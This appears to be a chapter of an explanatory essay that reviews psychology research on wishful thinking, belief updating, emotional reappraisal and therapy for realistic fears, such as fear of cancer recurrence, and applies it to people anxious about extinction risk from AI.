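A person may soon forget the exact figure, whichever wording she chooses. In *Familial breast cancer*, patients who had learned their risk from a clinic were very unsure of the number about three months later. The clinic had carefully avoided the words "low risk", yet some patients came to believe that their risk might be lower than the general population's. Others couldn't accept that their risk was too low to justify special screening.

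## Experiments on wishful thinking about risk

The patients who came to believe that their cancer risk was unusually low may have misheard or forgotten what the clinic told them, but they may also have wanted it to be low. Wishful thinking, or desirability bias, is hard to detect in such cases because hopeful people often have other reasons for hope. In experiments, researchers therefore give people a reason to prefer one answer and check whether their judgement moves towards it.

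### Patterns that could bring a shock

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test, a series of five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. Participants wore a device on one wrist that gave electric shocks they had rated between 7 and 9 on a pain scale from 0 to 10. Before each trial, they learned which tilt was dangerous. If the patch tilted that way, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers had no effect on the shocks, but they could win money for judging the tilt correctly, which gave them a reason to report what they saw.

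Participants answered correctly 72.3% of the time when the patch was safe and 68.6% of the time when it was dangerous. The dangerous tilt alternated between left and right, so a habit of answering "left" can't explain the gap. The next three experiments were online and replaced the shock with a possible loss of money.

| Participants | What they judged | Threat | Gap in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns |
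|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing 10p or £5 | 16.5 points |
| 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 points |
| 407 | Whether more of 100 dots were red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 points |

Fear does not seem to have simply caused more mistakes. If it had, participants would have done best when they had nothing to lose, but in two experiments that included such trials, their accuracy on them fell between their accuracy on the other two kinds of trial. The 81% who correctly said afterwards what had caused the losses were about as biased as everyone else, which suggests that the bias did not come from a feeling that answering "safe" would protect them.

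In the fifth experiment, half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever one of the patterns appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50p whenever one appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. Those facing losses leaned towards the safe answer by about 14 points, while those hoping for gains leaned slightly towards the disappointing one. People seem to deceive themselves more readily when they fear a loss, as people who fear extinction do, than when they hope for a gain.

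We can't infer from these gaps how far a wish could move someone's p(doom), and Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. In the shock experiment, participants also said how sure they were of each answer. On average, they put the chance that they had just seen a dangerous patch at 48.6%, when the true figure was 50%. A shift that small could not take anyone's p(doom) from 30% to 3%. But participants only glimpsed each patch, whereas a person worried about AI has months to choose what she reads and whom she believes.

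The experiments also don't show that wishful thinking calms people. Participants who leaned further towards the safe answer tended to report slightly more anxiety about losing money. Anxiety may have made them lean that way, but if so, they were still anxious.

### Why "it is all uncertain" leaves room for a wish

In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for patches with an easy or moderately difficult tilt and about 8 points for the most difficult ones. The bias also grew with difficulty in the three online experiments. An ambiguous picture leaves more room for self-deception than a clear one.

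Paying people to be accurate mostly didn't help. The researchers raised the prize for a correct answer from €1 to €20 in the first experiment, and from 5p to £10 in two of the others. Participants took longer and said they concentrated harder for the larger prizes, but in the first three experiments they were no more accurate and no less biased. Extra effort could hardly help because the patches had already disappeared.

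The dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so participants could count them. The 36 people who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no clear bias. The 214 who said they never counted were right 73% of the time. A larger prize for accuracy reduced bias among those who sometimes counted, but not among those who never did.

Someone who calms herself by thinking "it is all uncertain" may be right about the evidence. But if she replaces Hubinger's 10% with a range of 1% to 25% and then settles near 1%, she has made a second judgement, under the conditions in which Engelmann and colleagues found the most wishful thinking. Her intention to be honest gives her little protection, since participants who were trying hard to win £10 were also biased.

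She can also decide for herself how unclear the evidence about AI is, whereas the participants had no control over how blurred the pattern was. She may be more willing to call the evidence hopelessly unclear when it frightens her. No amount of effort will let her determine whether AI will cause extinction, but she can look up narrower facts, such as what Hubinger wrote or how often current systems disobey instructions.

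*Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* reports that optimistic people overestimated the chance of a reward when they were uncertain, and that the bias disappeared as their uncertainty fell. This is consistent with what Engelmann and colleagues found about ambiguity. But the same people showed no such bias about losses, which is nearly the reverse of Engelmann and colleagues' result.

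### Hopeful guesses and honest probabilities

Earlier studies had given wishful thinking much weaker support. In their 2007 review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl concluded that the evidence for it was limited, despite the common belief that people expect what they want. They also suggested that wanting something might make people less optimistic about it. Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covered experiments in which researchers had made an outcome more or less desirable. According to Windschitl (2010), it included only outcomes the participants couldn't control. Most people can't control how AI turns out either.

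Many of the positive results came from a card game. A participant learns how many cards in a deck are marked and whether she will win or lose money if a marked card is drawn, then predicts whether the drawn card will be marked. When half the cards are marked, people strongly tend to predict the card they hope for. According to Engelmann and colleagues, the meta-analysis found wishful thinking in outright predictions like these, but not when people stated a probability or said how confident they were.

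*The Desirability Bias In Predictions* offers the explanation that people may judge the odds realistically but predict the outcome they want when they have to guess arbitrarily. Someone who knows that half the cards in a deck are marked has no better reason to predict a marked card than an unmarked one, so she may as well predict the one she wants.

A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% can say "I think we'll be all right" without bias, because her own estimate makes survival more likely. But wishful thinking can affect the estimate itself if it is a guess. If 2% and 15% seem equally defensible to her, choosing between them is a bit like predicting a card draw with even odds, and she may choose 2% because she prefers it. Estimates of AI catastrophe may therefore be more vulnerable to wishful thinking than the probabilities in most of these experiments, where people had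 firmer information.

Doubts about the bias have eased somewhat since the review. *Not by desire alone* cites later studies that found the bias when researchers assigned people's preferences at random, and when they offered as much as $50 for an accurate answer. Engelmann and colleagues, who still relied on the 2007 meta-analysis in their summary of the field, list several more recent failures to find the bias, including a study where it appeared in only one of three tasks. Nearly all of these experiments used possible gains, which may explain the mixed results.

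### Good news and bad news about the same danger

People might also stay hopeful by accepting good news about a risk and ignoring bad news. In 2011 Tali Sharot and two colleagues reported evidence of this from a task that dozens of studies have since copied or adapted. Participants estimate their risk of a misfortune such as burglary or card fraud, see how often it happens to people like them, and later estimate their own risk again. Suppose the true rate of burglary is 30%. Someone who first said 40% might come down to 32%, while someone who said 20% might go up only to 24%. Both first estimates were off by ten points, but the person who received good news changed their estimate twice as much.

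Punit Shah and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016). According to Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?*, they argued that even perfectly rational people would look optimistic on such tests, because bad events tend to be uncommon. The problem is easiest to see in an older kind of study, which asks people to compare their own risk with the average. If one person in ten will get a disease, and everybody has a good idea of their own chances, nine in ten will correctly say that they are less likely than average to get it. A researcher who adds up their answers could wrongly conclude that the group is too optimistic.

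A similar problem can arise in Sharot's task. Suppose Anna thinks that the average risk of burglary is 40% but puts her own at 20% because she has good locks. She then learns that the average is 30%. That is higher than her estimate for herself, so the researchers count it as bad news. But burglary is rarer than she thought, and if her locks are as good as she believes, she should lower her own estimate to about 14%. The researchers would record that she moved the wrong way. If more people rate themselves below average than above it, cases like hers will make the group seem unwilling to accept bad news.

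Sharot and her colleague Neil Garrett had already tested other ways of sorting news into good and bad. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), they found that people still responded more to good news about their own risk. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017), they replied to Shah's group and reported the same bias for pleasant events, where good news means a higher probability. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compared people's revisions with those a rational calculator would make from the same starting beliefs, and found that only the people favoured good news.

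Shah's side then tested events that people care little about. If people revise their estimates unevenly for these too, wishful thinking can't be the cause. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported this uneven revision. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, disagreed. They asked 100 people about events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and found no difference in how much people revised their estimates after learning that an event was more or less likely than they had expected. They also pointed out that three of the four analyses Burton's team had run on its own data showed no bias, including one that used a method Shah's group had previously recommended.

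Neither side is neutral, and Garrett and Sharot hadn't registered their plan for the 2023 study in advance. The pattern does seem to recur. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (2022), Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, including Shah, found that healthy people revised their estimates of misfortunes more after good news than bad, while people with depression didn't. Their results for pleasant events were inconclusive. But repeating the task can't show whether wishful thinking or the scoring method causes the pattern. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* reports a simpler tendency to revise too little in general.

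Even if the bias is real, it may not apply to extinction. The 2014 study found that when people judged the risk to the whole population, their prior beliefs could explain why they revised their estimates unevenly. A person may hope that good locks will protect her from burglary, but human extinction would kill her too. Some people may still think they would be spared. Véliz suggested to The Irish Times that many technology executives might overestimate how much their fortunes and bunkers protect them.

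Climate change is a closer comparison because it is also a shared danger. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, people estimated the chances of 20 harmful consequences, saw scientific projections and then estimated again. The study reports that those who gave more weight to good news later did less for the environment. Nobody could run the same test properly for AI, because researchers have no agreed projection to show participants.

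### Fear can also raise an estimate

People seem to accept bad news more readily under threat. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) told 19 people in London that they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic, on camera, in front of a panel of judges, and gave them six hard maths problems to attempt in 30 seconds. Another 16 people expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Both groups then did Sharot's task, and nobody had to give the speech.

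The people who expected an essay revised their estimates more in response to good news than bad. Those who expected to give a speech responded to good news much as the others did but were more responsive to bad news, so they treated the two about equally. Expecting a speech affected how people judged unrelated risks such as burglary and card fraud. Similarly, someone anxious about a job interview may find an alarming article about AI more persuasive than she would when calm.

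The researchers repeated the task with 28 firefighters on duty in Colorado. The more anxious ones gave more weight to bad news and, in one analysis, less to good news. Both groups were small, and something else linked to the firefighters' anxiety may have changed their answers. The London result also depends on the disputed task. If that result is right, short-lived fear made people more even-handed rather than too gloomy. Garrett and colleagues suspect, though, that prolonged fear could lead to pessimism and then to more fear.

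Garrett's result seems to conflict with Engelmann's shock experiments, in which anxious people leaned towards safety. But Garrett's participants saw a definite percentage, while Engelmann's had to interpret something they had only glimpsed. Garrett's participants also couldn't have made the speech less frightening by believing that burglary was rare. Someone frightened of AI may accept each new warning too readily while alarmed, then at bedtime use the vagueness of the evidence to persuade herself that she is safe.

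Some people deliberately expect the worst to soften the disappointment if it happens, a habit psychologists call defensive pessimism. Engelmann and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether people spend a lot of time imagining what could go wrong. Those who scored higher tended to show less wishful thinking, though the link was clear only after the researchers excluded participants who had found the instructions difficult. Some participants consistently leaned towards the dangerous answer.

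Bracing for the worst works poorly for extinction, since no one would survive to benefit from it. It makes more sense for earlier events, such as an alarming new model or a failed safety law. A person who keeps her estimate at 60% so that bad news won't shock her is adjusting it for comfort just as much as someone who lowers it to 1%.

Pessimism can also be a form of insurance. In the experiment with possible gains, a participant who said she hadn't seen a winning pattern might still get the accuracy bonus if she won nothing else. Engelmann and colleagues suspect that this explains why that group leaned towards the disappointing answer, since people who described themselves as risk-seeking hardly did so. Someone who predicts that AI will take her job may likewise get some satisfaction from being right if it does.

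Low mood also makes people more pessimistic, but not more accurate. *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people with symptoms of depression were too pessimistic about good things happening to them. A frightened person therefore can't assume that her estimate of AI catastrophe is realistic just because it gives her no comfort.

### Belief as a source of comfort

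Economists usually treat a belief as a tool for making decisions, so a false one is simply a worse tool. In 2005 Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed that people also get pleasure or distress from what they expect, and hold the beliefs that best balance pleasant anticipation against the cost of bad decisions. Engelmann and colleagues built a version of this model for their shock experiment and added the mental effort of deceiving oneself. In that version, the amount by which a person lowers her estimate of the danger is

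reduction = F ÷ (M + 2λ)

where F is how much the danger frightens her, M is the reward for being accurate and λ (lambda) is how hard it is to deceive herself.

The model predicts at least a little self-deception because a small error does very little harm. Suppose F is 10, M is 40 and λ is 30, in invented units. If she lowers her estimate by one percentage point, she gains 0.1 units of comfort and loses only 0.005 units in rewards and effort. Her net gain is largest at ten points, where she gains 1 unit and loses 0.5. At 20 points she gains and loses 2 units, so she is no better off than if she hadn't changed her estimate.

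If nothing she does depends on the estimate, M is zero and the best reduction rises from 10 points to about 17. If the evidence is also so vague that λ falls to 10, the best reduction is 50 points, enough to bring most people's p(doom) to zero. Brunnermeier and Parker's original trade-off doesn't count the effort, so it implies that a person whose decisions make no difference should believe whatever comforts her most.

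AI extinction looks like an extreme case of this, since almost nobody can prevent it alone. But people's estimates still affect their own lives. Someone wrongly convinced that the world will end by 2030 may give up a career or spend her pension. Someone who wrongly believes the risk is zero may never support a safety law. Because one vote rarely decides anything, her false belief does her almost no harm, but if millions of voters reason the same way, the result could seriously harm everyone.

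The experiments give the model only partial support. Under the model, larger prizes should have reduced the bias, but they mostly didn't. When the possible loss rose from 10p to £5, people reported more anxiety, but the bias grew by less than three points, which could have been chance. Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest that self-deception has no drawback up to a limit set by how clear the evidence is, and is impossible beyond it. If so, wishful thinking about AI depends more on the vagueness of the evidence than on how terrible extinction would be or how little one person can do about it. The original trade-off also doesn't easily explain why anyone is frightened of AI. If people could believe whatever they liked about dangers beyond their control, Coxon's post would have alarmed very few of them.

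### Not wanting to know

People who depend on vague evidence for comfort have a reason to avoid making it clearer. Engelmann and colleagues cite research finding that people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, tended to be optimistic and reluctant to take the genetic test for it. Such cases don't prove that wishful thinking caused the optimism. In *Making the future too bright* (2024), a press release about the shock experiments, Engelmann says that wishful thinking helps people cope with anxiety, but according to the release, too much optimism can stop them from getting information they need.

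Avoiding information doesn't guarantee relief. In 1998 Caryn Lerman and colleagues studied families with a high inherited risk of breast cancer and reported psychological harm among members who had declined genetic testing.

People can't take a test to find out whether AI will cause extinction, but they can stop reading about the subject, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers has described avoiding it. Someone who avoids it keeps their existing estimate, which may not be comforting. For example, someone who stopped reading after seeing one of the headlines that got Hubinger's date wrong would not learn the correct date.

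## Experiments on reappraisal when the threat is real

In Engelmann's experiments, people leaned towards the safe answer without meaning to. People also reappraise on purpose, which psychologists study by asking them to think differently about something upsetting and then measuring how they feel. Some of these studies used real political events that participants could do something about, which are more like the threat from AI than a laboratory shock is.

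### Changing the belief or changing the goal

A situation upsets us when what we think is happening conflicts with what we want, so we can reappraise it in two ways. We can change our view of what is happening (reconstrual) or change the goals we judge it against (repurposing).

Suppose a reader who has accepted Hubinger's figure of 10% reads Cantrill, decides that AI could not kill everyone without robots that nobody has built, and lowers her estimate to 3%. She has used reconstrual, and she may be right or wrong. Another reader uses repurposing. She keeps her estimate at 10%, but she now judges the next ten years by how much time she spends with her children instead of by whether they will lead to a long retirement. This year, she can have most of what she now wants.

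Only reconstrual changes the probability directly, but repurposing might still affect it indirectly. According to *Enhancing reappraisal of negative emotional memories with transcranial direct current stimulation*, the changes in thought and feeling that follow reappraisal may influence how likely people think future outcomes are. If the second reader notices a month later that her 10% has become 5%, and she has learned nothing new about AI, she should probably return to 10%.

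Reconstrual is easier when several explanations fit the evidence, which is also when wishful thinking is easiest. Repurposing is easier when a situation could serve more than one goal. Extinction would serve almost nobody's goals, but living with the possibility of it can serve some goals, for example by prompting a person to end a family quarrel or leave a job she dislikes.

### How much calmer people become

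People feel better on average after reappraising, according to Ford and Troy (2019), who cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Webb, Miles and Sheeran. The review *Flexible Emotion Regulation* describes the effects in meta-analyses of reappraisal as small to medium.

Two experiments from June 2017 illustrate an effect of that size. Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, showed 600 people who had voted for Hillary Clinton a two-minute video about Donald Trump's first hundred days as president. They asked roughly half, chosen at random, to see the events in a less upsetting way, and suggested, for example, thinking that it would all look like "a blip" in 20 years. They asked the rest to let themselves feel whatever they felt.

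Afterwards everyone rated their negative emotions from 1 to 7. People who reappraised averaged 3.71 in the first experiment and 3.93 in the second, compared with 4.22 and 4.43 for the others. Researchers usually divide this difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, which here gives an effect size of about 0.3. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had reappraised would be calmer about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if reappraisal did nothing. In a pilot test, the video had raised negative emotion from about 2.0 to 4.2, so the reduction of about 0.5 points from reappraisal was a little under a quarter of that increase.

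Participants were randomly assigned to reappraise or not, so these experiments are good evidence that reappraisal caused the difference. The other group's instructions probably didn't make them much more upset than usual, since they ended up about as upset as the pilot group. But participants gave their ratings right after a short video, so the ratings can't show whether anyone felt better a month later.

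Some of the suggested thoughts would be useless to someone frightened of AI. For example, the thought that American democracy is resilient and the trouble will soon pass can apply to a bad government, but not to extinction. People can also feel worse after trying and failing to reappraise, perhaps because the situation offers few realistic alternatives.

It's unclear how much trying harder would help her. In an earlier study, Ford's team showed 285 Clinton voters a similar video without telling them how to react. Those who said they had succeeded in reappraising were less upset (a correlation of −0.32, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse one), while those who said they had tried hard were only slightly less upset (−0.12). This might mean skill matters more than effort. But participants rated their feelings before they rated their success, so some may have inferred from feeling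 calm that they had succeeded.

### Whether anything can be done

In 2013 Troy, Shallcross and Mauss argued that reappraisal helps in many situations but not all. According to Ford and colleagues' summary of the result, successful reappraisal was associated with worse psychological health when people were under more stress that they could control. *Reappraisal—but not Suppression—Tendencies Determine Negativity Bias After Laboratory and Real-World Stress Exposure* cites the same work as evidence that reappraisal is especially suited to stress that people can't control.

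The likely explanation is that a person who can't change her situation can at least change how she feels about it. If she can change the situation, feeling better may lead her to put up with it instead. For example, someone who learns to feel fine about a bullying manager may never ask for the transfer that would have solved the problem.

The finding is only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned people to be good at reappraisal or to have problems they could solve. Some people with solvable problems may have had other troubles, such as illness, that kept them from solving those problems and also made them unhappy.

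An ordinary citizen has little control over AI risk. She can't stop a company from training a model, so the 2013 finding suggests that reappraisal would suit her. But she does control her savings, her vote and whether she writes to her representative. Similarly, the Clinton voters couldn't reverse the election, but they could protest against what the new government did.

Someone who works on AI has more control. Coxon could resign, and an engineer who finds a flaw in a safety test can report it. She should do so before she tries to feel better about the flaw, because it is a source of stress she can control. She can't control what rival companies do, so she may need reappraisal for that part of her fear.

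Reappraisal can also reduce guilt. Ford and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made take-it-or-leave-it offers for dividing resources. Those who reappraised made more unfair offers because they felt less guilty about them. In a similar game, recipients who reappraised accepted more unfair offers. An engineer who calms her doubts about her own work this way could become more willing to risk other people's safety, though a game about sharing resources is only a rough guide to that.

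A person can adopt the belief "It's out of my hands" because it is comforting, just as she can adopt a low p(doom). "It's out of my hands" is easier to check, because the engineer can find out who approves the safety test and whether they have changed a decision before.

### Calmer voters and political action

People who are upset about politics are more likely to protest, donate and volunteer. Ford and colleagues therefore suspected that people who calm themselves would do less. Across six groups totaling 1,552 Clinton voters, those who reappraised more took or planned less political action.

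| When | Participants | What they reported about reappraisal | Correlation with political action |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 140 students | Use since the election | −0.27 |
| Around 1 December 2016 | 222 online workers | Use in the week after the election | −0.15 |
| Early March 2017 | 285 online workers | Success during a video | −0.28 |
| Mid-March 2017 | 305 online workers | Success during a video | −0.22 |
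| June 2017 | 305 online workers | Success during a video | −0.19 |
| June 2017 | 295 online workers | Success during a video | −0.13 |

The students reported what they had already done, while the other groups reported what they intended to do. Plans predicted behaviour fairly well. When 145 people in the second group answered again in late January, what they had done correlated at 0.64 with what they had planned. But the link between reappraisal and what they had done was weaker, at −0.09, and could have been due to chance. A second analysis, better suited to data in which many people had done nothing, did find a link.

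These correlations have an alternative explanation. Someone who cares little about politics will find it easy to stay calm about Trump and won't go on a march either. The researchers controlled for age, gender, ethnicity and social class, and separately for how liberal people were. The correlations mostly held, but people with the same political views can still differ greatly in how much they care about politics.

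The two June experiments avoid this problem because participants were randomly assigned to receive the instruction to reappraise. Those who received it were calmer but did not plan less political action. On a scale with a maximum of 88, they averaged 16.5 points in the first experiment, compared with 14.9 for the others, and 16.9 compared with 16.6 in the second. They planned slightly more action in both experiments, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

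Ford and colleagues think that two effects cancelled out. Reappraisal calmed people, which made them less inclined to act, but being told how to feel may have annoyed some of them into wanting to act more. As evidence for the first effect, they show that reappraisal reduced negative emotion and that calmer people planned less. But they randomly assigned the instruction, not the emotion, so the link between feeling calmer and planning less is only a correlation. They didn't measure annoyance at all. Their account may be right, but the simplest reading of the experiments is that telling people to reappraise made them feel better without measurably reducing their plans to act.

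The kind of reappraisal may also matter. In the first experiment, one of the suggested thoughts was that Trump's presidency was a wake-up call. That is closer to repurposing, since it treats a bad event as useful for getting people to act, so the researchers dropped it from the second experiment. The relief was about the same size without it. An AI researcher who treats her fear as a reason to work on safety is doing something similar, and she doesn't need to lower her estimate. The two experiments can't show whether this kind of reappraisal protects motivation better than the other kind, because neither tested the wake-up call on its own.

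### Good days, bad days and later studies

Ford, Feinberg and three other colleagues studied this again in *The Political is Personal* (2023), surveying 198 Americans about politics daily for two weeks and later 811 others daily for three weeks in November and December 2019, during the impeachment investigation of Trump. On days when people reappraised more successfully than usual, they felt better and were slightly less motivated to act. In the larger study, one extra point of success on a scale from 0 to 6 went with 0.13 points less negative emotion and only 0.02 points less motivation.

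These results compare different days in the same person's life, so a lasting indifference to politics can't explain them. But the news might, because on a quiet day it is easier to stay calm and there is less to protest about. When the researchers also compared people with one another, those who generally reappraised well were not significantly less motivated than those who didn't.

Distraction showed much the same pattern. Each extra point of success at distraction was associated with 0.12 points less negative emotion and 0.03 points less motivation. A frightened person who watches a film without changing her estimate may therefore face the same small trade-off as one who talks herself into a lower estimate.

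In an experiment from the same project, 1,277 people used various strategies to manage their feelings about politics. The experiments gave causal support to the central findings of the diary studies, according to the abstract reprinted in *Correction to Ford et al. (2023)*, which fixes one author's affiliation. This is a reason not to treat the June 2017 result as final.

Another team has since found the same correlation. In the conference abstract *Political Is Personal*, Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar (2026) report surveying 1,188 people five times through the 2024 US election. Those who managed their emotions successfully felt better and intended to take less political action. The benefits to well-being differed between racial groups.

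The climate study described earlier fits the same pattern, since people who favoured good news did less for the environment. But it measured how people revised their beliefs rather than whether they were trying to calm down, and it was also correlational.

Doing less isn't always a mistake. Suppose a student plans to leave university to campaign against AI because a headline got Hubinger's date wrong. Once she learns the correct date, she may reasonably decide to finish her degree first. Ford and colleagues point out that strong negative emotion can also lead to unproductive or even violent action. Their studies measured how much people did or planned, not how useful it was, so a dozen angry posts could count for more than a useful letter to a politician.

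### Keeping some of the anger or fear

Some people would rather not calm down. In the University of Toronto's *Too upset to stay engaged*, Ford mentions students affected by the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, who said publicly that they wanted to stay angry so that they would keep pressing for changes to gun laws. She thinks this can be good but calls it "a heavy burden" over a long time. She suggests people might use reappraisal to get through the day while staying in touch with the emotions that motivate them. For example, someone campaigning for AI regulation could reappraise her fear at bedtime and let herself feel it again when she writes to her representative.

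In the larger diary study, participants also reported whether they had accepted their emotions without trying to change them. According to an abstract quoted by Nieman Lab, people who did this successfully reported greater well-being and were no less politically active. But the detailed results show that, after controlling for reappraisal, distraction and hiding one's feelings, an extra point of successful acceptance was associated with only 0.01 points more psychological well-being on a given day, and with no clear change in negative emotion. A person who accepts her fear of AI doesn't have to revise her estimate, but she will probably remain about as afraid.

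## Clinical trials of disputing a realistic fear and of stepping back from it

The people in Ford's studies managed their feelings on their own, usually for a few minutes or days. Therapists teach similar skills over weeks, and researchers have tested this training on people who can't simply dismiss what frightens them, such as patients who fear their cancer will come back. Nobody seems to have run such a trial on people frightened of AI.

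### Working through the thought

Suppose a mother sees a therapist because she keeps thinking "AI will kill my children". In decatastrophizing, she and the therapist would ask how likely that is, how bad it would be and how she would cope.

If she were afraid of a plane crash, they could look up the accident rate together, and it would be far lower than she feared. When they look up the risk from AI, they find Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and a survey in which some researchers answered 100%. The therapist can't tell her which is right. He can still help her change "AI will kill my children" to "AI might kill my children", which is more accurate, because very few researchers are anywhere near certain of catastrophe, and probably slightly less frightening. With the plane he could go on to "it almost certainly won't happen", but he has no records to justify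 saying that about AI.

The question about severity works when people have exaggerated how bad something would be. A man who dreads blushing during a speech may admit that his audience would forget it within a week. No parent will admit anything similar about the death of her children, and a therapist who pressed the point would probably lose her trust. Even the Albert Ellis Institute (2012), named after a pioneer of disputing frightening thoughts, warns in an article about coping with terrible events that telling people things "could be worse" is sometimes inappropriate or unhelpful, even if it is true. It recommends accepting that the event has happened and then asking whether one can still be happy in spite of it. The mother has no such event to accept, because her children are alive, but she can ask whether she can be happy in her actual circumstances, with living children and an uncertain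 future.

Coping is the hardest part to adapt. Nobody would be left to cope with extinction, so the therapist has to ask about something earlier, such as how the client would cope with another year of alarming headlines, or with a child who asks whether the headlines are true. The client can answer these questions whatever the probability of extinction is, and the answers may help her live with the threat, but she may notice that they don't reduce it.

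### When the frightening thought may be true

Stirling Moorey, a London psychiatrist, was one of the first therapists to adapt cognitive therapy for people with cancer. His 1996 chapter "When Bad Things Happen to Rational People" is about using the therapy with people in real trouble. In the notes to a podcast, *A Beloved and Brilliant Voice from the Past*, his former teacher David Burns writes that Moorey asks patients whether a negative thought is realistic, whether it is helpful, and whether they could see the situation another way.

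The first question is whether the distress is healthy or needs treatment. A bereaved man who thinks "I'll miss the wonderful times we had" is sad about something true, and he usually doesn't need a therapist. Burns contrasts him with a young woman who blamed herself for her brother's suicide and thought she deserved to die too. A therapist would dispute her thought because it is false. On this view, some of the mother's fear may be healthy, since a person who loves her children and believes they are in danger ought to be worried. If she also thinks "I was wicked to have children", a therapist can dispute that without knowing anything about AI.

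The second question is for thoughts that pass the first. Moorey's example is a tightrope walker who thinks, mid-walk, "If I fall I will die". The thought is realistic but not very helpful at that moment. An hour earlier it would have helped by making him check the rope. Likewise, the mother might need to think about AI when she decides how to vote but gain nothing from thinking about it at three in the morning.

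This question can help the mother decide when to think about the danger, but it has no bearing on how large the danger is. The tightrope walker still believes that a fall would harm him, but he puts his attention on his feet. It would be easy to misuse the question by deciding that a 10% chance of extinction is an unhelpful belief and replacing it with 1%.

For the third question, Moorey suggests seeing the glass as both half empty and half full, or focusing on what one can control. This is a form of the reappraisal that Ford and others tested in the laboratory, and it too can be done without changing one's estimate of the risk.

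### Fear that a cancer will return

Among groups that researchers have studied in large numbers, people who have finished cancer treatment are probably the most similar to the mother. Their cancer really could come back and kill them, and no therapist can promise that it won't. Tauber, O'Toole and colleagues (2019) note in *Effect of Psychological Intervention on Fear of Cancer Recurrence* that mild fear can alert people to new symptoms and encourage healthy habits. Severe fear can lead people to see doctors too often or to avoid the tests that would detect a recurrence.

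*Randomized trial of ConquerFear* (Butow, Turner and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known trial, which took place in Australia. It included 222 people who had completed treatment for curable breast cancer, bowel cancer or melanoma between two months and five years earlier, and who scored above a clinical cutoff for fear of recurrence. The researchers randomly assigned 121 to a therapy called ConquerFear and 101 to relaxation training. Both groups had five sessions, so time with a sympathetic professional couldn't alone explain a better result for ConquerFear.

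According to *Conquer fear*, the published plan for the ConquerFear trial, therapists aimed to change how patients responded to thoughts about their cancer returning, rather than concentrating on persuading them that it was unlikely to return. Patients practised directing their attention and noticing thoughts without getting caught up in them. They examined their beliefs about worrying, such as the idea that it keeps a person safe. They also worked out what mattered to them, set goals to match, received information and discussed sensible screening.

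Both groups started with average scores in the low to mid 80s on a scale from 0 to 168, according to ecancer (2017). In an earlier conference abstract, *A randomised controlled trial (RCT) of a psychological intervention (Conquer Fear)*, Butow and colleagues reported that scores fell by 18.1 points after ConquerFear and by 7.6 after relaxation. That is an effect size of 0.44, so a randomly chosen ConquerFear patient would have improved more than a randomly chosen relaxation patient about 62% of the time.

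Healio (2017) reports that six months after therapy, average scores had fallen by 27.2 points in the ConquerFear group and 17.8 points in the relaxation group. ConquerFear was still ahead, but the relaxation group had improved about two-thirds as much. The relaxation itself may have helped them, or the regular meetings with a therapist may have. Some would probably have improved anyway, because a trial that admits only very frightened people will include a few who joined at an unusually bad time. The average ConquerFear patient still had roughly two-thirds of her original score. Someone who tries this kind of therapy for fear of AI can hope for moderate relief, some of which a relaxation course might also provide.

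Tauber and colleagues combined 23 controlled trials of psychological treatments for this fear, with 2,965 patients. The average effect was 0.33 immediately after treatment and 0.28 at follow-up, an average of about seven months later. The benefit was about 2.2 points on the 0-to-36 severity scale that ConquerFear also used.

They also compared two families of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which treats distress by changing how people think and act. Traditional CBT works on the content of thoughts, for example by testing whether they are biased or false. Newer versions work on habits such as worry and rumination, and on how people relate to their thoughts. Immediately after treatment, the newer therapies had an average effect of 0.42, compared with 0.24 for traditional CBT, and chance alone would not easily explain the difference.

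This looks like good evidence for stepping back from a fear instead of disputing it, but it has several weaknesses. The comparison is between separate trials with different patients and therapists, so patients weren't randomly assigned to one family of therapies or the other. By the follow-up, the difference was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the newer therapies' advantage had shrunk. All but four of the people who wrote the review had contributed to trials in it, although they had registered their plan in advance.

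By contrast, later evidence favors CBT. *Comparison of the effects of cognitive-supportive-relaxation multimodal psychosocial intervention* (2026) compares treatments for breast cancer patients indirectly, using trials that tested each against usual care or another treatment. CBT lowered scores on a questionnaire about fear of the disease progressing by 5.8 points compared with usual care, and mindfulness lowered them by 2.8. CBT ranked first, but its lead over mindfulness could have been due to chance.

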